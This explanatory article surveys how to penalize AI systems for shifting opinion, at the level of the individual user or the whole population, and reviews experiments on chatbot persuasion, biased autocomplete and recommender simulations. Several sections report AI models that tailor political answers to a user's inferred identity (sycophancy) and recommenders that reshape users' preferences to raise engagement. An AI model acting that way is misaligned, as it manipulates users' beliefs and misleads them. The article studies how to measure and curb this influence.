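# Penalizing Population-Level Opinion Shifts versus Individual Preference Change

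## Opinion-shift penalties and the two levels at which opinion changes

An opinion-shift penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that penalizes the system for changing what people think. Developers of chat assistants and of recommender systems (the software that picks posts, videos or products for each user) could apply such a penalty at either of two levels. A per-user penalty measures how far each user's opinions or preferences move from a baseline, then sums or averages those distances over users. A population penalty measures how far the distribution of opinion across a population moves from a baseline.

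The choice between penalizing population-level opinion shifts and penalizing individual preference change matters most for systems with very many users. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who drafts a mildly favourable post about AI in education, clicks "Improve my post" and publishes the model's more enthusiastic version. One such edit is trivial, but they ask what happens when the same model nudges millions of people the same way. No deployed system is known to use either kind of penalty, so the case for each rests on proofs, simulations, experiments with people and proposals.

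### Charging a system for its side effects

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score for doing its task. A score for the task leaves out almost everything else. In an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent earns reward for getting from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Nothing in the reward concerns the vase, so the agent breaks it. The remedy is to subtract a side-effect penalty:

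total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world the designer compares against. The function d measures how far the current state departs from it, and the weight β sets the penalty per unit of departure. Walking through the vase saves the agent only a moment, so a small penalty is enough to make it go around. In Krakovna and colleagues' second example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent it from doing the task. Under a penalty, it can still make the omelette because the large reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

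Designers choose d and the baseline separately, and either choice can go wrong. One candidate for d that Krakovna and colleagues examine reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), summarizing this literature, notes that researchers often use the world in which the agent does nothing as the baseline. For opinions, the equivalent baseline is what people would have thought without the system.

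Weighting a penalty more heavily can also make an assistant less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents received requests for favours, some of which would damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among these trap requests from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain in safety came from helping less. A penalty for shifting opinion could have a similar effect, since an assistant can avoid influencing people by telling them less.

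### People's opinions as part of the environment

An agent's environment includes the people who use it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants gave their view of a statement, read an AI's response and answered again. On statements of opinion, agreement with the AI's stance rose from 50.0%, which was fixed by design, to 65.2%. A system can also influence users without arguing. When it learns a user's preferences, it adapts its behaviour to them, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that the adapted interaction then changes those preferences. Some preferences are also easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximizes long-run engagement has an incentive to shift users towards them. That incentive led Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*,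 to treat such shifts as side effects and penalize a simulated recommender for them.

Unlike breaking a vase, changing someone's mind may be an improvement, and it is sometimes the task itself, as in tutoring. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) has this ambiguity in its own data. When participants revised their views after reflecting with an AI, the revision could mean that they had weighed other perspectives or that the AI had steered them. A distance d gives the same number in both cases. The designer therefore has to decide which changes are unwanted, and does so outside the formula by choosing the questions to monitor, the baseline and the weight.

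### Belief, preference and expressed opinion

In everyday use, "opinion" can mean a belief, a preference or an expressed opinion. A belief is a view about how things are, for example that AI tutors raise exam results. A preference is a ranking of what a person wants. Someone may believe that AI tutors raise exam results and still prefer a human teacher. Carroll and colleagues formalize preferences as the value a user attaches to each possible item of content. An expressed opinion is what the person says, posts or ticks on a survey.

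The sociological literature uses "opinion" broadly. In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) use it to cover preferences, expectations, beliefs and sentiments, because their mathematics requires only a number for each person. Here, too, it is convenient to use the word broadly, to mean a person's position on a numerical scale for one question, whether about facts or what the person wants.

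Expressed opinions need separate treatment because they can differ from what people think. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) explains the classic cause, social pressure, which leads people to voice the view of those around them while privately holding another. *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (2018) cites a finding that over a third of jurors in criminal trials would have voted privately against their own jury's decision. AI editing is a second cause. When a language model strengthens the opinion in a draft, readers see the stronger opinion, though the author's own may not have changed. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore use two numbers per person, one for the underlying opinion and one for the opinion others perceive.

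A penalty computed from posts has the same gaps. It penalizes edits that changed nobody's mind and misses people who changed their minds but said nothing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* raises the same worry about law, that rules based only on behaviour let a system alter preferences as long as no immediate behaviour follows.

### Five people on a scale

Suppose five people, A to E, place themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), and their answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The opinion distribution is the share of the population at each position, here one fifth at each of the five values. It doesn't record who holds which position, so it would be the same if A and E exchanged answers.

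The mean is 5. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far opinions typically lie from the mean. The five differences are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Their squares average 4, so the SD is the square root of 4, which is 2. A fall in the SD means opinions have moved closer together, which is one form of homogenization, a loss of variety across a population.

The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions as wholes. It is the least average movement along the scale that would turn one into the other. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) defines it through transport plans, each of which lists how much of the population to move from each starting position to each final one. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the plan that makes this average smallest. On a single scale, that plan is easy to find by sorting both lists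 of positions and matching them in order from lowest to highest.

Three changes to the five people show how this distance differs from the movement of individuals.

| | Before | A and E each move 1 inward | A and E cross over, to 7 and 3 | A and E swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
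| SD | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Average individual movement | – | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Wasserstein distance from before | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The inward move and the crossing end in the same distribution, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 for both, although people moved five times as far in the crossing. The swap involves the most movement of all, but its distance is zero. The distance can never exceed the average movement of individuals, because their actual moves are one of the available plans. The type 2 variant squares each distance before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives long moves more weight. For the inward move, it is 0.63.

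### How opinions move from one round to the next

To predict what a system will do to opinions, researchers need a rule for how people respond to what they read and hear. The one that recurs most in this field is the model of Friedkin and Johnsen, in which each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion and the opinions they encounter:

x(t+1) = λ · x(0) + (1 − λ) · m(t)

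Here x(0) is the person's initial opinion, and m(t) is the average of the opinions the person encounters in round t, with more influential sources counting for more. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the person's stubbornness. (Notation varies. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, use λ for susceptibility to others, the exact reverse.)

Person E starts at 8, has a stubbornness of 0.8 and listens equally to B at 4 and D at 6. The average that E encounters is 5, so E's next opinion is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. If a writing assistant raises every post E reads by half a point, E encounters an average of 5.5 and moves to 7.5 instead, a difference of a tenth of a point after one round. Tsirtsis and colleagues show that the network can amplify a small bias into a much larger shift in the average opinion, because E's neighbours read E's posts in turn.

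If B and D don't change, E stays at 7.4 in every later round, because the formula uses the initial 8 each time. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives the usual reason for anchoring people to their initial opinions, which is that earlier outside conditions formed those opinions, so they reflect the group's history. Without the anchor, the model reduces to older ones in which people only keep averaging and can reach full consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen wanted one mechanism that could produce both conformity and lasting disagreement, and the anchor makes lasting disagreement possible. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite support for the model from human experiments and real-world data, though using a single weight per person is still a drastic simplification.

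Lanzetti and colleagues adapt the rule to recommender systems. In their model, each user forms a new opinion by averaging their initial opinion, their current opinion and what the system recommends, and users do not interact with one another.

### A million users

For a larger case, consider a million users of one system whose opinions on one question follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 680,000 of these opinions lie within one unit of the mean, and about 23,000 lie more than two units above it.

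Suppose the system moves every user up by 0.1. For an individual that is a slight change, well within what a conversation with a friend might cause. But the whole distribution also moves up by 0.1, and about 40,000 people cross from below the old midpoint to above it. In a referendum that divided the public at that point, an even split would become 54 to 46. If the small moves were all towards the middle instead, the mean would stay the same, but fewer people would hold extreme opinions, and the million people would become more alike without anyone having moved far.

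The opposite case needs large individual moves that cancel out. If every user jumped to the mirror-image position, so that someone at 1.5 went to −1.5, the average user would move about 1.6 units and the bell curve would stay the same. Lanzetti and colleagues reach the same result in a more natural way. Each user receives one recommendation, drawn at random from a distribution identical to that of the initial opinions, and keeps receiving it. If initial opinions carry no weight, every user ends up at their recommendation. The expected squared shift per user is twice the variance, a typical move of about 1.4 units in the million-user case, but the population's distribution ends up where it began. In their simulations, the mismatch fades as people hold more firmly to their initial opinions, so the result shows that the mismatch is possible but not how often it occurs on real platforms.

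Researchers studying either people or simulated agents already report the two levels separately. In the deliberation experiment of *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, participants moved by nearly the same total amount in all three arms (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79). These totals don't show whether group members moved towards each other, so the researchers also measured the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes a simulation with 200 human-like agents and 80 AI agents that argued against the initial majority. It reports the final share of each stance separately from how often individual agents switched stances. On feminism, the AI agents converted few agents, but the distribution still changed because supporters moved to having no clear position.

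A developer who wants to penalize a system for its influence has to decide which of these changes to penalize. A per-user penalty is large for the mirror-image jump and small for the universal move of 0.1. Since ordinary use of any informative system shifts people a little, the developer will probably tolerate small individual moves, and may therefore allow a system that makes a population more alike. A population penalty is zero for the mirror-image jump, even though the system has reversed the opinions of nearly a million people. For the universal move, the average individual shift and the Wasserstein distance are both 0.1. Whether that is negligible depends on whether the developer is considering one user or the 40,000 who changed sides.

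## What experiments show AI assistants do to opinion

In experiments so far, one encounter with an AI system has shifted average opinion by about 2.5% to 13% of the answer scale's length. Slightly slanted history summaries produced the smallest shifts, and chatbots instructed to persuade produced the largest. Even the smallest is larger than the shift of 0.1 standard deviations that moved 40,000 of a million imaginary users across the midpoint. The effect on the spread of opinion is much less certain because most of the experiments compare averages. The best evidence suggests that conversations with chatbots leave the spread unchanged or widen it slightly.

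### Ordinary conversations about policy

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, measured both individual change and spread. They had 4,088 US participants rate policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 10, talk to a chatbot and rate the same proposals again. The 65 proposals ranged from a monthly grant of $1,000 for every adult to whether chatbots may tell jokes that some people find offensive. The chatbot was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the chatbot, which served as a discussion partner and had no instruction to persuade. The rest, the control group, chatted with it about travel.

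After about ten minutes of discussion, individual ratings had changed by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. Around 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The averages ignore direction, so a move from 4 to 5 and a move from 5 to 4 both count as 1. They also include ordinary inconsistency, because people often give slightly different ratings when they answer the same question twice. Views shifted significantly more in the discussion group than in the control group, so the conversations had an effect, but they probably don't account for all of the change.

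The SD of the ratings rose by 0.11 on US politics and by 0.10 on chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as their standard of legitimate influence. In these polls, a representative group receives balanced briefings and holds small-group discussions before giving its views again. When earlier samples of Americans considered the same proposals this way, the SD fell by 0.13. The rise after the chatbot conversations was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). A difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if discussing the proposals had no effect on spread. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that chatbots make people's opinions more alike, and only weak evidence that they drive them apart.

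The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican followed a similar pattern. It shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and grew by 0.03 in the chatbot conversations, a change indistinguishable from zero. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a fellow citizen from the other party would, though they did not test this explanation.

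Average opinion did move in a consistent direction. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it in the conversations too, and the control group showed no such pattern. The six models also had much the same effect on people's views, although participants rated some as far more enjoyable and convincing than others. If products from six companies move people in similar directions, spreading users across the companies does little to cancel out the shift in the population's opinion.

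Different penalties would count very different amounts of change in these results. A penalty based on absolute individual movement would count about a point per person, some of it noise. One based on the standard deviation would count a tenth of a point, and one based on the gap between the parties would count almost nothing.

### Slanted suggestions and default summaries

Many people also encounter AI-written opinions without starting a conversation. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, told PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that her team began the research because autocomplete had spread through email, documents and social media. The team, which included the information scientist Mor Naaman, ran two experiments with writing assistants it had deliberately biased and published the results in *Science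 Advances* in March 2026.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions from an AI assistant. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant finished the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the US constitution. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who did not. The shift occurred even among participants who accepted none of the suggestions.

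About three quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, so a developer can't measure this kind of influence by asking users whether they were influenced. Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team had warned people before and after the task, and "nothing helped". To illustrate the effect on a population, he told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

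The Cornell team deliberately biased its assistant, so the half-point effect shows what a slanted assistant could do, not what existing ones do by default. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a model's default behavior in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Their 1,912 participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 US student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, while others read factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o that framed the events in one of three ways. For the default version, the researchers only told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they induced a liberal or a conservative slant.

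Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Those who read the default summaries averaged 3.57, against 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. If that difference held for other events and lasted, about 56,000 of the million users in the earlier example would cross the midpoint. Both assumptions are optimistic, because the experiment covered only two events and measured opinions immediately after the reading.

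The slanted versions are more informative about the spread of opinion. The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by nearly the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, so the spread barely changed. The conservative summaries moved conservative readers 0.17 points in the conservative direction and had no significant effect on the other two groups, which widened the distribution at one end. A single text given to everyone can therefore increase the spread of opinion if it moves only people who already lean its way.

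### Assistants under instructions to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI systems can be when their task is to persuade. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points relative to a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after paid preparation and with cash prizes on offer, and members of the public raised it by 4.7 points.

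The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An assistant could therefore probably avoid a penalty by telling people less.

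Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

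The table below puts the average shifts on a common footing. It leaves out the individual changes from *DeliberationBench*, because those ignore direction.

| Experiment | What people encountered | Average shift | Share of the scale's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Default AI history summary | 0.10 on a 1–5 scale | 2.5% |
| Williams-Ceci's team, as reported by Science News | Deliberately biased autocomplete | Almost 0.5 on a 1–5 scale | About 12% |
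| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with an AI told to persuade | 12.9 on a 0–100 scale | 13% |
| Same participants, 5 to 10 months later | No further treatment | 1.9 on a 0–100 scale | 2% |

Persuasion in one direction can also narrow the distribution of opinion, since opponents have further to move than supporters. Of the participants who initially opposed the position and talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it. If a persuasive assistant moved the five people from the earlier example, at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, up by 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, their mean would rise from 5 to 6.6 and their SD would fall from 2 to about 1.2. On a real platform, the outcome would depend on who did the persuading. Rival campaigns that each reached only their own supporters could widen the distribution with the same technology.

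### How varied the answers are

A different route to homogenization needs no persuasive intent. If millions of people ask the same few models about the same topics and receive similar answers, they may come to know and think similar things. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge*, measured how similar the answers are. They gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and broke the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million separate claims. After grouping the claims that meant the same thing, they calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity of each model on each topic, a measure that ecologists use to count species:

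D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i, and D is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four equally common claims give a D of 4. If one claim makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, D is only about 1.2, because a reader would nearly always see the same claim.

Every model scored lower for variety than a baseline made up of the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, or 15.7% less. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives the shortfall as 18.7%, but that is how much higher the search results scored than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues regard the gap as a minimum because their sampling method undercounts the variety of the search results.

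They also found that answers became substantially more varied over about three years of model releases in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains in a single generation. Models gave more varied answers when they could use retrieved web pages than when they could not. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. But Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often return a small set of standard answers to questions with many valid ones.

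Diversity across 200 requests measures the range of answers a group of users would see collectively, so it suits a question about populations. The comparison with search is less secure because people who read only the first two or three results see much less than 40 pages contain. If they all read the same results, searching may be more uniform in practice than the baseline implies.

Some evidence suggests that the uniformity of language models' output carries over into what people write. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) collects this evidence, though it is an opinion article rather than a systematic review. When language models polish Reddit posts, news articles or personal essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it gets harder to predict an author's politics or personality from them. In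 experiments on creativity, people who had help from ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike.

Both findings concern texts, and a writer whose essay no longer reveals their politics may still hold the same politics. The experiments with opinionated writing assistants come closer to showing an effect on belief, because participants' stated opinions shifted in a later survey as well as in their essays. But the researchers had set up those assistants to promote a particular view.

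### Chatbots that adapt to each user's politics

Wright and colleagues did not vary who was asking, but real users reveal a good deal about themselves, and several audits have found that models respond to it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only the asker's claimed identity. Across 30,990 responses, the models' political answers changed with that identity. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) summarizes the result as a liberal lean that shrank when the user was conservative. It also cites a finding that sustained argument over several turns produces two to three times as much sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) as a direct question.

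An AI assistant's stance can shift from user to user even when users don't state their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries and found that their stance also changed with the user's choice of terms and the assumptions built into a question. People on opposite sides of an issue may therefore get systematically different information from the same system. According to *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues found that models adjusted their agreement and confidence to the user's inferred ideology in most conversations.

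*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates adapting to an opinion the user has given from adapting to a label such as "conservative". To adapt to a label, a model has to predict what a typical conservative thinks and shift its answer towards that. A conservative who favours strong unions might therefore receive answers suited to a conservative who doesn't. If such answers persuaded people, members of each political camp would grow more alike while the camps stayed apart or moved further apart. The audits can't confirm this because they measured what models wrote, not what readers came to believe.

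### From uniform answers to uniform beliefs

A small calculation shows how adaptation changes the argument about homogenization. Suppose a person with opinion x reads an answer at position m and moves a fraction w of the way towards it. Let c be the model's default stance and k the strength with which the answer follows the user:

m = c + k(x − c)

With k = 0, everyone receives the same answer. With k = 1, the answer matches each user's opinion exactly, and with k above 1 it is further from c than the user's opinion. Reading the answer multiplies the user's distance from c by 1 − w(1 − k). If w is the same for everyone, the population's SD is multiplied by the same factor.

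For the five people with an SD of 2, and w = 0.1, a uniform answer reduces the SD to 1.8. Answers that follow users halfway (k = 0.5) reduce it to 1.9, and exact mirroring (k = 1) leaves it at 2. If the answers overshoot users' positions, the SD rises, for instance to 2.1 at k = 1.5. Adapting to users therefore slows homogenization, but under this rule it pushes people apart only when the model takes a more extreme position than the user. The audits show that k is above 0 on political questions, but that doesn't establish whether it ever exceeds 1. A model could also make users more confident in the views they already hold without changing those views.

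Uniform answers thus lead to uniform beliefs only if several conditions hold together. Different users must receive similar answers, which seems likelier for the history of K-pop than for abortion. The answers must also persuade them to a similar degree, and the conservative history summaries didn't. Finally, users must start on different sides of the answer, or at least at different distances from it, because an equal shift in the same direction preserves the differences between them. *DeliberationBench* tests these conditions together, with current products and real disagreements, and found no fall in the spread of opinion after one conversation.

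One conversation may be too short a test, and small convergent effects may build up over years of use. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer than earlier studies of persuasion by conversational AI, which had stopped at one or two months, but they studied one-off persuasion and name the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. The effects may never amount to much if people forget most of each conversation before the next, but if each conversation renews the last, someone who consults the same assistant every day might carry a shift closer to 13 points than to 2. Sourati and colleagues, who expect homogenization, also acknowledge a lack of longitudinal studies of how sustained reliance on language models affects thinking. None of these experiments tracked the spread of opinion among the same people through months of ordinary use.

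## How to penalize change user by user

To train a system under an opinion-shift penalty before releasing it, a developer has to predict how the system would change its users. Two papers from 2022 are the starting points for doing this user by user. Carroll and colleagues predict how a recommender would shift each user's preferences and subtract a penalty for the shift. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the system's incentive to cause such shifts but do not penalize shifts that happen anyway. Both groups tested their methods only in simulation.

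### Learning how preferences change from past choices

A platform's logs record which slates (lists of items) each user saw and which items the user chose. The logs don't record preferences, so Carroll and colleagues infer them. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item x as a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives x · uₜ, the item's value to that user. Their choice rule assumes that users pick high-value items more often, though not every time.

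A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the logs. The training data doesn't include preferences, but the network must capture how they change to keep predicting choices well.

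To find out what a new recommender would do to a user, the developer runs the trained model forward:

1. The model estimates the user's current preferences from the logs.
2. The new recommender picks a slate.
3. The model draws a likely choice from that slate.
4. The slate and the choice join the user's history, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging over many runs gives the expected path of that user's preferences. Two further networks estimate how the same user would have changed under a different recommender from the start. One infers the user's initial preferences from later choices, and the other simulates forward from those preferences.

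The choice rule is the weak point because different preferences can lead to the same choices, so we can't determine a user's preferences from the logs alone. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a moderately wrong rule, its estimates were still close to those of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the simulated users worked. A more seriously wrong rule made the estimates worse.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

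The designer names some preference changes that seem trustworthy, which Carroll and colleagues call safe shifts, and penalizes departures from them. This avoids having to define a bad change. Carroll and colleagues use two references. The first is the user's initial preferences, u₀, which means penalizing every change. The second, which they call natural preference shifts, is the path the user's preferences would take under a recommender that picks items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender, though whether it is a sound substitute is open to dispute.

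The distance between the user's actual path and a safe one is:

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe ]

π is the recommender's policy, its rule for choosing slates, and xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under that policy. uₜ^π is the user's preferences as they developed under π, and uₜ^safe is the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. E averages over chance, and Σₜ sums over the steps. D is how much more the user values the chosen items than the user would have without the recommender's influence.

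In the simulation, each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite. Suppose a user's preference started at 130°, the recommender has moved it to 250°, and the user picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 0.94 to them now and would have been worth −0.77 at the start, so this step adds 1.71 to D.

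D depends on the item the user picks, so it isn't strictly a distance. If the user has moved 60°, from 130° to 190°, and picks an item at 160°, the step adds nothing because the item is 30° from both positions. With an item at 140°, the step adds −0.34, and the penalty becomes a small bonus. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could easily substitute another measure.

The penalized objective is engagement minus a weighted penalty for each reference:

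J(π) = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ^π ] − ν₁ D(u^π, u₀) − ν₂ D(u^π, u^rnd)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties, and u^rnd is the path under random recommendations. (One line of the published pseudocode adds D to the reward, but the text and the equations subtract it.) Because D is a difference of values, the terms combine. As long as ν₁ + ν₂ is below 1, maximizing J is the same as maximizing:

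Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ^π + ν₁′ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂′ xₜ · uₜ^rnd ]

where ν₁′ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂), and likewise for ν₂′. The recommender therefore has to find items that suit the user as they are, as they were at the start and as they would have become by themselves. The experiments gave the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third each.

### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues gave their simulated users initial preferences clustered around 130°, with an SD of 20°. At each step, users drifted towards preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose more predictably when their preferences were near 80°, and especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. They compared recommenders that maximize immediate reward with ones that use reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize long-term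 reward. Each figure below is an average over 1,000 simulated trajectories, and sums can differ in the last digit because of rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, unpenalized | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, unpenalized | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
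| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized RL earned the most engagement, but by their original standards users would, on average, not have valued the items at all. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement would probably disagree. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is less impressive than it looks because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize exactly that sum.

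These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real developer would have to train on the learned model instead, and the penalty worked almost as well in that setup, with a true sum of 15.52. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalized one trained on it when the true figure was 3.36, so it badly underestimated how far that recommender had shifted users' preferences in unwanted ways.

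Plots of the whole group show that under unpenalized RL, users left their starting preferences and gathered in one region of the circle, which the scores don't capture. The short-term recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree, while random recommendations left users more spread out. Carroll and colleagues find the gathering worrying and ask what it would mean if the circle were a political axis, but their objective has no term for it. The objective averages separate scores for each user, so two recommenders with the same scores for every user tie, even if one brings all the users together and the other scatters them. The penalty did reduce the gathering here, because users who stay near their own starting points can't all move to 270°. The simulation already tracks every user and could report the distribution of preferences at each step, but the training doesn't use that distribution.

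### Choices in designing a per-user penalty

Carroll and colleagues' D is one of many possible designs. On a numerical scale, the designs differ mainly in how they transform each person's change and how they combine the results. The table applies four versions to the five people on the scale from 0 to 10.

| Penalty | All five move 1 point | One moves 5 points, four stay |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 5 | 5 |
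| Sum of squared changes | 5 | 25 |
| Largest single change | 1 | 5 |
| Sum of changes beyond a tolerance of 2 points | 0 | 3 |

Squaring each user's change penalizes one large change more than many small ones with the same total, which suits a developer who worries about a few users being radicalized. Penalizing only the largest change protects the worst-affected user most strictly, but it relies on a single estimate, and among a million users the largest apparent change may well be an error. Adding a tolerance, below which changes aren't penalized, excludes the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers but also any real change of the same size.

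Users could set the tolerance themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person who clicks less once their opinion has drifted too far from where it started. In the model, this person's long-run opinion stays within the chosen tolerance, while someone who always clicks ends up biased towards the recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a user who eventually stops clicking. That user drifts less but loses the benefit of the content, so stopping is worthwhile only for people who care enough about keeping their original opinion.

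The designer also has to decide when to measure change. Someone who moves 0.1 points a week in the same direction has moved 5 points after 50 weeks. A penalty on squared weekly changes adds up to 0.5, while a penalty on the squared distance from the start is 25. If the weekly penalty ignores changes of up to 0.2 points, it is zero. Measuring from a fixed starting point catches slow drift, but it also penalizes everything the person has learned since. Carroll and colleagues add up the gap at every step, so a lasting change receives a larger penalty the earlier it happens.

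Some preferences, such as a reader's taste for a mix of book genres, don't fit on one scale. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) measures changes in such a mix with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ more. The paper's purpose is to help a recommender keep up with changing tastes, but a developer could use the same number as a penalty.

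### Removing the incentive instead

Farquhar and colleagues observe that a recommendation can earn clicks by matching what the user already likes or by changing what the user likes so that later clicks are easier to get. Their path-specific objective gives credit only for matching. They call a person's preferences a delicate state, meaning a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate.

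To score an action, the designer picks a default, such as random recommendations, and estimates what the user's preferences would be under it. The designer then calculates the action's reward as if the user had those preferences. Since no action can alter the preferences used in the calculation, the system gains nothing by changing the user. If simulating a default is too difficult, the designer can assume a simple rule for how preferences usually evolve or hold them fixed.

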